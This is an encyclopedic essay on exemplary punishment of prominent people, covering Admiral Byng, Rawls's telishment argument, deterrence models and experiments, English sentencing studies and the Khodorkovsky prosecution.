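# Exemplary punishment of prominent figures to deter elites and dissidents

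## What exemplary punishment is and who it is meant for

Exemplary punishment means punishing one person mainly to change the behaviour of others who watch. Kings, ruling parties and elected governments have used it against ministers, officers, business owners and writers, with penalties ranging from dismissal to death.

Every case has five parts. The punisher is whoever inflicts the penalty or orders it, and the target is the person who suffers it. The charge is the offence the punisher names in public. The audience is the people whose behaviour the punisher wants to change, and the lesson is the conclusion they are meant to draw, usually something like "do that, and this will happen to you". The charge and the lesson can differ. In 2003 the Russian state charged the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky with fraud and tax evasion, but other magnates took the case as a warning about politics.

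Administrative punishment, imprisonment and violence reach far fewer than 1% of Chinese journalists and lawyers. In *Amplifying Silence*, Stern and Hassid (2012) ask what keeps the rest in line. Part of their answer is "control parables", stories about people who went too far, from which listeners infer which acts are dangerous. Officials have little control over the lesson people draw, because colleagues have to work out for themselves why someone was punished, and much of that is guesswork.

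### Deterrence and the other uses of a punishment

Specific deterrence, which some studies call "direct deterrence", means that the punished person stops the conduct for fear of being punished again. General deterrence, or "indirect deterrence", means that people who were not punished hold back because they saw or heard of the punishment. Exemplary punishment aims at general deterrence, so it hardly matters whether the target reforms.

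Exemplary punishment is easily confused with incapacitation, retribution and mass terror. Incapacitation stops the target from acting. An imprisoned editor, for example, cannot publish a newspaper, whatever anyone else learns from the arrest. Retribution punishes wrongdoers because they deserve it, regardless of the consequences. Mass terror harms so many people, with so little regard to what they did, that nobody can find a safe way to behave. Exemplary punishment depends on onlookers being able to tell what to avoid, so indiscriminate violence tends to undermine it.

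One arrest can serve several of these purposes. When police jail the leader of a protest movement, they remove its organiser and please people who thought the leader deserved punishment. They may also frighten both the leader and the followers out of further protest. One way to tell the purposes apart is to ask what the punisher would lose if nobody heard of the arrest. A ruler who only wants a dangerous rival out of the way loses nothing by secrecy and may prefer it, but a warning to others works only if they hear of the punishment. The test is rough because motives mix and punishers seldom state them.

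### Grain, an admiral and a chicken

People often connect the practice with an ancient story told by Herodotus (1920, trans. A. D. Godley). Periander, the tyrant of Corinth, sent a herald to ask Thrasybulus, the tyrant of Miletus, how he could govern his city most safely. Thrasybulus walked the herald through a field of grain, repeatedly asking why he had come, while he cut off the tallest ears and threw them away until he had ruined the best of the crop. He gave no other answer. The herald reported that he had met a madman, but Periander understood that Thrasybulus was advising him to kill the citizens who stood out in influence or ability. He then finished whatever killing and banishing his father Cypselus had left undone.

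Aristotle's *Politics* reverses the roles, so that Periander gives the advice. Aristotle thinks the advice can be partly defended, and he compares it to ostracism, the Greek practice of sending a citizen away for a fixed term because wealth, friends or power gave that citizen too much influence. The comparison is apt because ostracism is a form of incapacitation, in which the city removes a person without alleging a crime, and the grain story is mostly about incapacitation too. The story mentions no charge, and Herodotus does not report what the surviving Corinthians learned, but it does tell a ruler to start with the most prominent people when choosing targets.

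Admiral John Byng's death gave Europe its catchphrase for exemplary punishment. In 1756 the British government sent him to the Mediterranean with ten undermanned ships to support its forces on Minorca. French troops landed on the island while he was on his way and were besieging the garrison when he arrived. He fought an indecisive battle with the French fleet and withdrew to Gibraltar, and the fortress surrendered about a month after the battle. During the fighting, his flag captain had told him that he could break from the line and make full sail for the enemy. Byng declined because he remembered that the navy had dismissed Admiral Thomas Mathews for doing just that at Toulon in 1744. The earlier punishment had made Byng cautious, an undesirable effect on an admiral.

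*Admiral John Byng*, by Royal Museums Greenwich, quotes the 12th Article of War, under which Byng was executed. It prescribed death for anyone who through "cowardice, negligence or disaffection" failed to do his utmost against the enemy. The court-martial acquitted Byng of cowardice but found that he had not done his utmost, so it had to sentence him to death. An older version of the article had let the court choose the sentence. Parliament removed that discretion after a court-martial condemned Baker Phillips, a junior lieutenant who had surrendered his ship, and some members complained that a senior officer would have been treated more leniently. Byng's judges unanimously recommended mercy, but George II refused it. On 14 March 1757, marines shot Byng on the quarterdeck of HMS *Monarch* in front of the whole crew and men from other ships, who watched from boats. In Voltaire's novel *Candide*,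 a bystander at the execution explains that the English find it good to kill an admiral now and then "to encourage the others".

Voltaire was mocking, and it is doubtful how much the people responsible for Byng's execution were thinking of the others. Ministers needed someone to blame for Minorca, and the public and the king were furious. Massie, in *The Execution of Admiral Byng*, quotes the naval historian N. A. M. Rodger, who rejects the common view that Byng died of political persecution, because his political friends were in office at the time and tried to save him. Rodger nonetheless thinks Voltaire was more right than he knew. In his account, officers believed after Toulon that misconduct was safe for anyone with support in high places, but Byng's death taught them that even the most powerful friends might not save an officer who failed to fight, and British captains became more aggressive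 than their opponents for generations.

Voth and Xu (2020), in *Encouraging Others*, quantify part of this. Officers related to Byng performed markedly better after his death. Across 963 courts martial, captains related to a convicted officer also fought much better afterwards, but officers who had other important connections improved little. The punishment therefore seems to have worked mainly on men who had just lost their protector, a narrower effect than fear spreading through the fleet. This leaves open whether the navy as a whole changed in the way Rodger believes. Either way, Byng's execution had some of the effects of an exemplary punishment, but there is little evidence that anyone intended them.

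The Chinese saying "kill the chicken to scare the monkey", by contrast, makes the intention clear. In the folktale behind it, a street entertainer earns a good living from a dancing monkey. One day the monkey refuses to dance, so the entertainer kills a chicken in front of it, and the monkey dances again. The chicken had done nothing wrong. The entertainer picked it because he could spare it, whereas killing the monkey would have cost him his income. Rulers are often in a similar position. They need most of their generals and business owners alive and working, so they cannot punish everyone whose obedience they want.

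In another tale attached to the saying, the victim is an eminent man rather than a chicken. At the start of the Zhou dynasty, some three thousand years ago, a king asked the statesman Jiang Ziya to find him an adviser. A scholar who lived on a mountaintop refused the post several times. Jiang killed him, expecting the next scholar to be too frightened to refuse.

### Why prominent people, and who is watching

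Punishing a prominent person, such as a well-known scholar, warns that person's peers more effectively than punishing someone obscure. This is partly because a ruler has to publicize the jailing of a minor clerk, while newspapers and gossip spread the news of a minister's arrest on their own. Onlookers also infer that if money, office and friends at court did not save this person, people with less of each are unlikely to do better. Formal models of deterrence represent that inference as a change in each onlooker's estimate of the risk.

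The inference has gaps, though. People with better friends than the target may still think they are safe, as the well-connected officers studied by Voth and Xu perhaps did. People far below the target may decide that only the prominent are punished, and not change their behavior. Prominent targets also have supporters or gain them. English crowds had burned Byng in effigy before his trial, but the severity of the sentence won him the support of much of the navy and the country, and the epitaph on his tomb calls him a martyr to political persecution.

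How well a punishment works also depends on who is watching. Elites are people whose money, office, followers or command of force could help or threaten a ruler. Dissidents are people who oppose the ruler openly, or who would if they dared. Both groups can see the same arrest and have reasons to respond differently.

Elites usually hold what they have partly because the ruler tolerates it. The ruler can therefore take a great deal from them without violence, and they can try to protect themselves with preemptive loyalty, offering praise, payments or obedience before anyone demands it. They have reason to do this only while they believe that loyalty will protect them. Elites who see loyal members punished along with disloyal ones have a motive, and may have the means, to send their money abroad or move against the ruler first.

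Dissidents are harder to win over with rewards, because the ruler has little to offer that they want. Many committed ones accepted the risk of prison before they began. The sympathisers around them, who have not yet done anything, are probably easier to frighten, but the jailing of an admired figure might also anger them enough to act. The journalists and lawyers in Stern and Hassid's work don't fit neatly into either group, because they have careers to protect, like elites, but their jobs give them regular occasions to offend. This reasoning from incentives suggests that the same punishment can frighten one audience and provoke another, but it does not establish how large any of these effects are.

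### Telishment

General deterrence depends on what onlookers believe about the target, so punishing an innocent person can deter them if they believe that person is guilty. The British philosopher E. F. Carritt used this point in 1947 to object to utilitarianism, the view that only good and bad consequences can justify an act. He argued that if a very cruel crime became common and the police could catch none of the criminals, it might be expedient to hang an innocent man as an example, provided that the authorities could frame a charge that everyone believed. It seems a utilitarian would have to approve.

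The philosopher John Rawls (1955) answered in *Two Concepts of Rules* by separating the justification of a practice from the justification of a single act within it. He imagines a son asking his father why a certain man was jailed yesterday. The father replies that the man robbed a bank and that a court found him guilty. If the son had asked why people put other people in jail at all, the father would have talked about protecting good people from bad ones. A judge must give the first kind of reason, which concerns a past offence, while a legislator gives the second, which concerns future consequences. On this view, Carritt's example has an unnamed official use a legislator's reasons to decide a particular case. Rawls asks who that official is and what rules give them the power to do so.

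So he describes the institution that the example would require, which he calls telishment. Its officials may arrange the trial and condemnation of an innocent person when they think this serves society, but only during a wave of offences like the one they allege. The officials are senior judges, who act after consulting the police chief, the justice minister and a group of legislators. He argues that nobody could easily check these officials or tell whether a given deception was authorised. Citizens would not know whether a convict had been punished or telished, whether to feel sorry for him, or whether the same might happen to them. Punishment, he argues, works something like a system of prices, which steers people away from some actions by putting a price on them. If the penalty can fall on people who did nothing, the prices change at random and no longer steer anyone. He concludes that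 a utilitarian case for telishment is "most unlikely".

That is a weaker conclusion than "impossible", and MIT OpenCourseWare, in its teaching notes on the essay, asks students whether utilitarian reasoning would definitely reject the institution. Rawls's argument also applies only to an institution whose powers the public knows about, and it takes the good of society as the standard. A ruler who frames a rival in secret has set up no such institution, and usually wants to stay in power more than to benefit society. Rawls counts it against the institution that citizens would wonder whether they will be next, but a frightened government may want them to wonder. The Moscow trials of the 1930s, in which Stalin's prosecutors convicted leading Bolsheviks of invented plots, came close to telishment without any of its safeguards.

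In much exemplary punishment the target did break the law, so it is not telishment. But the prosecution can still be selective, meaning that the authorities enforce a law against a chosen few of the many people who broke it. If half the town robbed the bank and the police arrested only the mayor's critic, the son who asks why this man is in jail can truthfully be told "because he robbed the bank," but that does not explain why the others are not in jail too. A rule that courts may convict only the guilty does not protect the critic, because he is guilty.

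Rawls's definition of punishment would exclude many of these cases. It requires that a state's recognised legal authorities take away some of a citizen's normal rights, after a trial with due process, for breaking a law that was already in force and that named both the offence and the penalty. By that definition, a tycoon whom the police hold for months without charge has not been punished, and neither has a critic whom a company bankrupts with lawsuits. Both cases may still frighten onlookers, which is what exemplary punishment needs. The person who inflicts it need not hold public office, as the entertainer with the chicken did not.

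The monkey's trainer killed the chicken himself, in plain view, but he may not have needed to. The monkey had to learn that refusing to dance meant dying, and it might have learned this without seeing who held the knife. Suppose that someone with a grudge quietly gives a prosecutor proof of a critic's real tax offences. The state punishes the critic and other critics may draw a lesson, but nobody learns who supplied the proof. It is unclear whether such a lesson can deter anyone if the people who are supposed to learn it cannot tell whom they must avoid offending.

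## How punishing one person can deter many

Most theories of deterrence assume that each onlooker weighs a gain against a risk. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his account, a person who cares only about gains and losses refrains from an offence when the probability of punishment, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. Suppose that a magnate values backing an opposition party at 10 and would lose 25 if the ruler punished him for it. He refrains if he thinks the chance of punishment is above 40%, because 40% of 25 is 10. Part of this account predates Becker. Ashworth's *The Common Sense and Complications of General Deterrent Sentencing* quotes Jeremy Bentham's 1789 rules for setting punishments, the first of which requires a punishment to at least outweigh the profit of the offence.

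Deterrence depends on how likely a magnate thinks punishment is, which may be far from the true probability. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) describes obedience to rules as a response to people's estimates of how likely they are to be caught and punished, and notes that a sanction changes the later estimates of the person punished. For exemplary punishment to deter others, they have to revise their own estimates after someone else is punished.

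Theorists have worked out two ways in which punishing one person could deter many. In the first, onlookers are unsure how harsh the ruler is and learn it from what he does to that person. In the second, they know how harsh he is and that he has little capacity to punish, but they also know whom he would punish first.

### Learning what kind of ruler this is

Suppose people know little about a new ruler. They think there is a 20% chance that he is tough, meaning that he punishes defiance 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he is mild and punishes it only 10% of the time. Someone thinking of defying him should then expect a 26% chance of punishment (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1).

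Now the ruler punishes a well-known person for defying him. The audience had given this event a probability of 26%, with 18 points from the possibility that he is tough and 8 from the possibility that he is mild. It should therefore raise its belief that he is tough to 18/26, or about 69%. The next person to defy him should expect punishment with a probability of 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 65%. Punishing one person has raised the perceived risk to two and a half times its previous level for everyone who heard the news.

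That is enough to stop the magnate, whose break-even point was 40%, but the punishment changes the behaviour only of people whose gain from defiance is between 26% and 65% of the penalty. People with less to gain were already obeying, and people with more to gain, probably including many committed dissidents, continue to defy.

The same arithmetic covers other sequences of events:

| What the audience has seen | Belief that the ruler is tough | Expected chance of punishment |
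|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 26% |
| One defiance, punished | 69% | 65% |
| Two defiances, both punished | 95% | 86% |
| One defiance, unpunished | 3% | 12% |
| One punished, then one unpunished | 20% | 26% |

The first punishment raises the perceived risk by 39 points and the second by 21, so a ruler who only wants to teach people that he is tough gets most of the benefit early. Letting one person off also cancels the effect of one punishment. The cancellation is exact only because the two types of ruler mirror each other in this example, but even with other numbers, a ruler who has made an example of someone has to stay consistent or keep people from hearing about the exceptions.

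The audience learns more from a punishment the likelier a tough ruler was than a mild one to impose it. If either kind would certainly jail an assassin, the audience learns nothing when one is jailed. It can learn a lot when a ruler punishes a minister with powerful friends. Suppose that a tough ruler would punish such a minister half the time and a mild one only 1% of the time. After the minister's fall, the audience should be 93% confident that the ruler is tough, and ordinary people should expect an 84% chance of being punished for defiance. This formalizes people's reasoning that if friends at court did not save the minister, nothing will save them. All of these inputs are invented, and real audiences don't agree on the starting odds.

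The example also assumes that a mild ruler won't pretend to be tough, though he might see that it would help him. Two papers from 1982 deal with this possibility, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both start from a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten had posed about a chain store. The chain has branches in many towns, and in one town after another a competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. A price war would hurt the competitor, but it would also cost the chain more than sharing that town's market. In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. The competitor in the second-to-last town can foresee this and knows that the chain has no reason to fight there either, so it opens a shop too. The same reasoning applies to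 each earlier town, back to the first. A fully rational chain therefore never fights and never deters anyone, a conclusion that Selten himself found implausible.

The 1982 papers add a little doubt. If competitors think there is a small chance that the chain likes to fight, even an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early on, because giving in once would reveal that it is ordinary. Competitors expect this, so they stay away until few towns remain. In Kreps and Wilson's model, if a competitor would lose as much from a fight as it would gain from entering unopposed, the probability needed to keep it out halves with each additional competitor still waiting, from one half with one competitor left to about one in a thousand with ten.

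By the same logic, a ruler who would rather spare a useful minister may punish him anyway because so many other ministers are watching. But if everyone expects mild rulers to imitate tough ones, a punishment hardly changes anyone's belief about which kind of ruler they have. They obey because either kind would punish them. So the jump from 26% to 65% should occur only in an audience that did not expect a mild ruler to punish. Mild rulers also have less incentive to imitate tough ones when few challengers remain, so a ruler whom everyone expects to lose power within months may have trouble frightening people even if he was harsh before.

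A ruler may deter people better if they can see his acts but not his plans. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* models a large population whose members meet in random pairs. In each pair, one member owns something valuable and the other can take it, after which the owner can yield or fight. Deterrence can often evolve when would-be takers know only what the owner did last time, but it always breaks down when they can find out the owner's exact strategy, including how often the owner fights.

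### One penalty and a public list

A ruler can deter many people with one penalty even if everybody understands him perfectly. Suppose a hundred people would each gain 10 from defiance and the ruler can impose only one penalty of 50, perhaps because he has one prison cell. If all of them defy him and he picks a victim at random, each has a 1% chance of losing 50. That is an expected loss of 0.5, which deters nobody. But if 99 of them obey, the hundredth would be sure to lose 50 by defying, so he obeys too. Universal defiance and universal obedience are therefore both stable. The tipping point is five defiers, when each expects to lose exactly 10.

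Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, two researchers on crime policy, studied this kind of tipping in ordinary law enforcement. Kleiman illustrates it with a classroom example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In a quiet class, the teacher can give her full attention to the one child who throws a spitball, and the others learn that they wouldn't get away with it. When the same class is in uproar, she is busy breaking up a fight, so the children learn the opposite. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) also finds that several stable levels of crime arise naturally when the authorities have to fix their enforcement resources in advance.

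Now the ruler numbers the hundred people, publishes the list and announces that he will punish the first person on it who defies him. Number 1 would be certain to lose 50 by defying him, so Number 1 obeys. Number 2 can see that Number 1 will obey, which leaves Number 2 next in line, so Number 2 obeys too. The same reasoning applies down to Number 100, so everyone obeys and the cell stays empty, although the ruler has no more capacity to punish than before.

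In Kleiman's own version, complying with a rule costs Al and Bob $10 each, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one violation per round. If both break the rule, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the $10 for complying, so neither complies. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al first, he complies. That leaves Bob as the only possible target, so he complies too. The abstract of Kleiman and Kilmer's article, reprinted in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), says that in their simulations concentrated sanctions needed less punishment than random ones to tip a population into compliance, especially if warnings came first. They suggest that the authorities concentrate on one group of offenders until it complies, then use the freed capacity to take on more people.

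Rulers rarely publish such lists, but prominence may partly serve the same purpose. If everyone assumes that the ruler would punish the most prominent defier first, the richest magnate has the most to fear, and once he visibly obeys, the second richest does. This is a conjecture about how elites reason, but it would help explain how a ruler with a handful of trusted prosecutors can keep hundreds of powerful people in line. It also means that counting trials can underestimate deterrence, because a list that works perfectly leads to no trials.

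The list is fragile because all hundred people have to believe that the ruler will stick to it and that everyone higher up will act sensibly. Someone willing to suffer can upset it. If Number 1 defies the ruler and accepts the loss of 50, the ruler has used his only penalty and the other 99 can defy him unpunished. If they see this coming, all of them will. The ruler would need a second penalty to hold the rest, and with ten such people at the top of the list he would need eleven. He could instead ignore Number 1 and save the penalty for Number 2, which works if everyone understands what he is doing. But an audience that is still learning about him may conclude that he is lenient. In the earlier example, one unpunished defiance cut the perceived risk from 26% to 12%.

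In *Gun for hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2012) tested a scheme similar to the list in the laboratory. Volunteers played in groups of four, and each received five tokens per round. Each token a player kept earned that player $3, while each token put into a common fund earned all four players $2. Each player therefore did best by keeping everything, but if all four did so they earned $16 each, against $41 if they all gave everything. A computer then acted as the "hired gun" and fined whoever had given least, by just enough to leave that player $3 worse off than the player who had given second least. Everyone wants to give slightly more than the lowest giver, so the only stable outcome is for all four to give all five tokens. Andreoni and Gee compare this to speeding on a motorway, where a driver only has to be the second fastest to avoid a ticket.

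The fine raised average contributions from 1.56 tokens in ten rounds without it to 4.57 in the ten rounds after the computer introduced it. When other groups had to pay for the hired gun, they hired it 85% of the time. Andreoni and Gee let players in some groups punish one another directly instead. Those players gave about as much as players who could hire (4.11 tokens against 4.16), but punishment cost them $5.86 per person, compared with $1.35 in the groups that could hire.

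A ruler would have a harder time than the computer, which always saw what each player gave and always imposed the fine. Obedience also made everyone in the group richer, which is presumably why they were happy to pay for the hired gun. The computer fined every player who tied for last place. Without that rule, four players who all gave nothing would have escaped, and Liu, Riyanto and Zhang (2019), in *Firing the right bullets*, point out that the mechanism relies on it to avoid a race to the bottom. The hired gun could therefore fine the whole group at once, but the ruler with one cell can't punish everyone, so he needs a list of names to settle ties without any extra punishment.

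### Why obedience has to buy safety

All of this assumes that people are punished for defiance. *A Theory of Demographically Targeted Repression* (Rozenas 2020) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's principle that a threat of punishment deters efficiently only if the punishment depends solely on what the individual does. If obedient people are punished as well, obeying does not protect them.

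Becker's condition needs a small change to allow for this. A person should weigh the gain from defiance against the penalty multiplied by the *difference* between the risk of punishment after defying and the risk after obeying. Take a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50 again, and suppose that the ruler punishes 40% of defiers and, through error or malice, 10% of the obedient. Defiance adds 30 percentage points of risk, which raises the expected penalty by 15, so people obey. Then a wave of arbitrary arrests raises the risk for the obedient to 25%, while the risk for defiers stays at 40%. Defiance now adds only 15 points of risk, which raises the expected penalty by 7.5, so people defy. The additional punishment has weakened deterrence. Telishment avoids this problem as long as onlookers believe that the victim was guilty, because they still think their own risk depends on their conduct.

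In Rozenas's model, a regime can lose would-be supporters as well as deterrence, because it can see which group people belong to but sees only imperfectly whether they have supported or opposed it. Some people who would have preferred to support the regime instead oppose it "defensively", hoping to bring it down before it punishes them by mistake. Punishing people for belonging to a group always weakens deterrence when each citizen's choice doesn't depend on what others do. Rozenas argues that a regime may still do it if it fears that several groups will rise up together, because treating them differently can stop them from joining forces.

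A government that often punishes the wrong people can still suppress a rebellion if it uses enough violence. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, considers civil wars in which civilians support whichever side is less dangerous to support. If three of every four rebel bullets hit government supporters, but only one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter, the government has to fire three times as many bullets to hit as many of its opponents as the rebels do. Most of those bullets will hit people who did nothing. Zhukov finds that moderate repression tends to increase rebel activity and that only extreme repression suppresses it. Repression that extreme relies on mass terror rather than on making examples of a few people.

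Imperfect observation also causes trouble among people who want to obey. *A Dynamic Model of Authoritarian Social Control* (Lagunoff 2024) describes a ruler who sets punishments and rewards according to a noisy signal of how closely each citizen has followed an official norm. If the punishment for a bad signal is too severe, citizens protect themselves by overshooting the norm and become more extreme than the ruler wants. Admiral Byng's caution at Minorca was a similar overreaction to an earlier punishment. To avoid such overreactions, Lagunoff's ruler chooses milder penalties than he could impose. He also has reason to go easy on the rich, since he can no longer threaten to take a fortune he has already confiscated.

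### Two tests in English courts

English judges have long passed severe sentences as a warning to others, and some politicians have been sure that this works. The home secretary Reginald Maudling told Parliament that "the Notting Hill case" showed severe sentences can check a new kind of trouble early (Hansard, 1971). He meant the four-year terms that a judge gave nine white youths for attacks on black Londoners in 1958. But the rioting had died down before the judge passed sentence, so the case is weak evidence of deterrence. A proper test would compare what happened after a sentence with what would probably have happened without it.

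A case in Birmingham provided a better opportunity to test deterrence. In November 1972 three teenagers robbed and badly injured a man in the Handsworth district. The following March a judge sentenced 16-year-old Paul Storey to 20 years' detention and the other two to 10 years each. The press covered the case heavily, and *Policing the Crisis*, a study of the panic over "mugging", has a chapter on the coverage in the national and Birmingham papers. In *Severe Sentences*, Baxter and Nuttall (1975) compared police figures for robbery and assault with intent to rob before and after the sentence in Birmingham, Liverpool and Manchester. They found no sign that the sentence had reduced these crimes in any of the three cities.

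In Hansard (1973), however, the home secretary Robert Carr reports that such offences in England and Wales fell by 12%, from 4,262 in the first half of 1972 to 3,765 in the first half of 1973. Almost half of the 1973 period came before Storey's sentence, so the fall cannot simply be credited to it.

The London riots of August 2011 led to many more punishments. The unrest began after police shot a man dead, and over five days people committed more than 5,000 crimes, mostly burglary, criminal damage and violence. The Lord Chief Justice, quoted by Ashworth, said the sentences should be designed to deter others. Bell, Jaitman and Machin (2014), in *Crime deterrence*, used the riots as a natural experiment on the grounds that nobody had expected such harsh sentences.

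*Does tougher sentencing deter crime?* (Jaitman and Machin, 2014) summarises the design and main results of a longer study that both co-wrote. The researchers first checked that sentences had become tougher. Courts were almost three times as likely to send rioters straight to custody as they had been to jail similar people for the same offences a year earlier, and the average sentence was about two months longer than the earlier average of 13 months. The researchers then tracked crime in small areas of London for six months. In areas without riots, the crime rate fell by about 3% from its average before the riots. It also fell in areas more than 3 kilometres from any riot, and in parts of England and Wales that had no riots at all. Types of crime that the rioters had not committed rose slightly, which the researchers interpret as offenders switching to crimes that the courts had not singled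 out.

Fear of punishment is not the only possible explanation for the fall. The police had taken many offenders off the streets, but that cannot easily explain why crime fell in places where nobody rioted. A general decline in crime does not explain it either, because other types of crime did not decline. More policing might also have contributed, but Bell and his co-authors found little evidence of it, and *The effect of the 2011 London riots on crime, policing and unemployment* (Braakmann, 2012) found that crime fell considerably in the affected areas with no change in police deployment. Unemployment rose there, which would not be expected to reduce crime. Deterrence looks like the best explanation for at least part of the fall, though the effect was modest and the study covers only six months.

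The courts apparently deterred people in 2011 but not in 1973, probably mainly because Storey's sentence changed only the penalty, and only in one case. Suppose a robber puts his chance of conviction at 5% and expects three years if convicted. If the news from Birmingham convinces him that one convicted robber in a hundred will get 20 years instead, his expected sentence on conviction rises from 3 years to 3.17. After multiplying by 5%, his expected prison time for a robbery rises by about three days. Even that assumes he follows the news and calculates his risk. Ashworth cites interviews in which imprisoned burglars typically had not known the likely sentence when they broke in.

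In 2011, by contrast, the police had arrested 4,600 people by the following September, and the courts worked fast in full view of the media. That could have raised the perceived chance of punishment along with its severity. In his survey of the research, Ashworth reports strong evidence that more certain punishment deters and only weak evidence that harsher punishment does. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for the English courts, commissioned a literature review that reached a similar view of severity, according to the passages Transform Justice quotes.

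The studies also differ in how small a change they could detect. Bell and his colleagues had data on small areas across London and could detect a change of 3%. Baxter and Nuttall compared police totals for three cities, where a change that small would have been indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuation. Their result rules out a large drop in robbery but not a small one.

Storey's case is much closer to exemplary punishment than the other, because one well-publicised sentence was supposed to frighten a large audience. Its failure suggests that publicity and severity are not always enough. But street robbers mostly expect to get away with their crimes, and a ruler's elites often can't. A tycoon who funds an opposition party or a minister who criticises the leader in public does so under his own name, and the main uncertainty is whether the ruler will choose to act. A single punishment can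 reduce that uncertainty. Elites also tend to have more standing to lose, and Ashworth cites research suggesting that people with more to lose socially are easier to deter. The naval captains whom Voth and Xu studied were in a similar position, since they fought in full view of their fleet and a court martial could examine their conduct in detail.

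## Choosing the target and the charge: the Khodorkovsky case

A ruler who wants to punish a tycoon for funding opposition parties usually has to charge him with something else, because donating to a party is legal. In Russia around 2000, another offence was easy to find. Most of the largest fortunes came from the privatisations of the 1990s, when well-placed buyers got state property at a fraction of its value and hardly anyone followed all the rules.

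Mikhail Khodorkovsky acquired Yukos, which became Russia's largest oil company, through a scheme called loans for shares. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged its shares in big companies as security. It didn't repay, so the banks sold the shares at auctions that they ran themselves, often to their own affiliates. Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, got control of Yukos for about $300 million, and by 2003 the company was worth more than $20 billion.

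### A true charge against almost anyone

Selective prosecution can convey a message that does not appear in the indictment. Suppose that 90 of a country's 100 richest people have evaded taxes, and that five of those evaders also fund opposition parties. Police arrest one of the five for tax evasion, a charge that is equally true of 89 other people. Prosecutors choosing a tax evader at random would have a 5.6% chance of picking one of the five, while prosecutors looking for the opposition's backers would be certain to pick one. An onlooker who had thought there was a 10% chance that the prosecutors had political orders should now put it at about 67%.

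Real cases are harder to interpret because prosecutors don't choose defendants at random. The richest person tends to have the largest tax bill and can most easily afford to support a political party. An honest tax inspector and a vindictive president might therefore choose the same person.

A true charge has practical advantages over an invented one. Prosecutors have documents to support it, and foreign judges find it harder to object. Other tycoons also know that similar documents exist about them. China and Saudi Arabia have held businessmen without any public charge, which avoids a trial but leaves onlookers less sure what the detainees did. The ruler does have to leave most of the guilty alone, because otherwise tycoons would gain no protection by staying out of politics.

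### From the Kremlin meeting to the pardon

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. That June, investigators spent three days holding Vladimir Gusinsky in jail on a fraud charge. His television channel, NTV, had been critical of Putin. Gusinsky agreed to sell his media company to the state-controlled gas producer Gazprom and left the country. In July, Putin met about twenty leading businessmen, known as oligarchs, in the Kremlin. By most accounts he offered not to reopen the privatisations if they stayed out of politics, but nobody published the terms, and accounts differ. Such a vague bargain suits a ruler because he can decide afterwards who has broken it.

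Khodorkovsky involved himself in politics. Before the December 2003 parliamentary election, he and other Yukos shareholders funded the liberal parties Yabloko and the Union of Right Forces, and some of them also funded the Communists. Yukos lobbied hard in parliament against higher oil taxes. At a televised meeting in February 2003, Khodorkovsky complained to Putin about corruption and brought up a suspicious purchase by the state oil company Rosneft. Putin replied by asking how Yukos had acquired its own reserves, and mentioned its tax troubles. That year Khodorkovsky was also merging Yukos with a rival, Sibneft, and talking to American oil companies about selling them a large stake.

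On 2 July 2003 police arrested Khodorkovsky's business partner Platon Lebedev over the 1994 privatisation of a fertiliser company. Khodorkovsky could have left Russia for good during the nearly four months that followed, but he stayed and toured the regions giving speeches. On 25 October armed officers boarded his plane during a stop in Novosibirsk and took him to Moscow, where prosecutors charged him with fraud and tax evasion.

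The tax authorities then accused Yukos itself of selling its oil through shell companies in low-tax parts of Russia. Their claims eventually reached $28 billion, according to *The Limits of Global Property Rights* (Ganga and Kalyanpur 2022). Courts froze Yukos's assets, which made it harder for the company to pay. In December 2004 the state auctioned its main production unit for $9.35 billion. The winning bidder was a company about two weeks old, which Rosneft bought within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft ended up with most of what was left.

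In May 2005 a Moscow court sentenced Khodorkovsky and Lebedev to nine years each, which an appeal court reduced to eight. Before they had served those terms, prosecutors tried them again for stealing the oil that Yukos's subsidiaries had produced over several years. The first court had convicted them of evading tax on the sale of some of the same oil. In December 2010 the second court sentenced them to 14 years, counted from their arrests, and later rulings shortened the term. Khodorkovsky asked for clemency without admitting guilt, and flew to Germany after Putin pardoned him in December 2013.

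### Politics, oil or tax

Yukos's former shareholders have long argued that the Kremlin destroyed the company to silence Khodorkovsky (AP, 2025). The timing supports them, because Yukos had been using its tax scheme for years, but the arrests began five months before an election in which he was funding several parties. Silencing one man is incapacitation, however, and the case counts as exemplary punishment only if deterring other magnates was a large part of the motive. The bargain of 2000 makes that plausible, because the others would have concluded that it no longer applied if the richest man in Russia had kept breaking it on television.

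Rosneft's gains suggest a simpler motive, that officials only wanted the oilfields and had no need to make an example of Khodorkovsky. But the auction came fourteen months after his arrest, so it's unclear whether they planned the seizure from the start or saw the opportunity later.

Putin may not have started the case. His former colleagues from the security services were competing for influence with officials who had served his predecessor, Boris Yeltsin, and who were closer to the oligarchs. The security group may have attacked its rivals' richest ally while Putin allowed it. Alexander Voloshin, Putin's chief of staff and a leading member of the Yeltsin group, resigned within days of the arrest. Igor Sechin, a leading member of the security group, became chairman of Rosneft in 2004.

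Yukos probably did break the law, and prosecutors may have pursued it for that reason, but this doesn't explain why they treated it so much more harshly than other oil companies that had used low-tax regions. Politics and greed together seem to explain more of the case than either does alone. Whatever the mix of motives, the other oligarchs could see that a man who had defied Putin had lost his company and his freedom, and that the offences in the indictment resembled their own.

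### What the international judges decided

The European Court of Human Rights repeatedly ruled against Russia but never accepted that the prosecutions were political. In 2011 it found that Khodorkovsky's arrest was unlawful and that his jailers had kept him in degrading conditions. But it required direct proof of a political motive and decided that he had not supplied it. In 2013, reviewing the first trial, it accepted that some officials might have had their own reasons to push for a prosecution. It still thought the case had a "healthy core", because the accusations were serious and an opposition politician has no immunity from them. In 2020 it found that the second conviction rested on a reading of the law that nobody could have foreseen, but again did not find a political motive.

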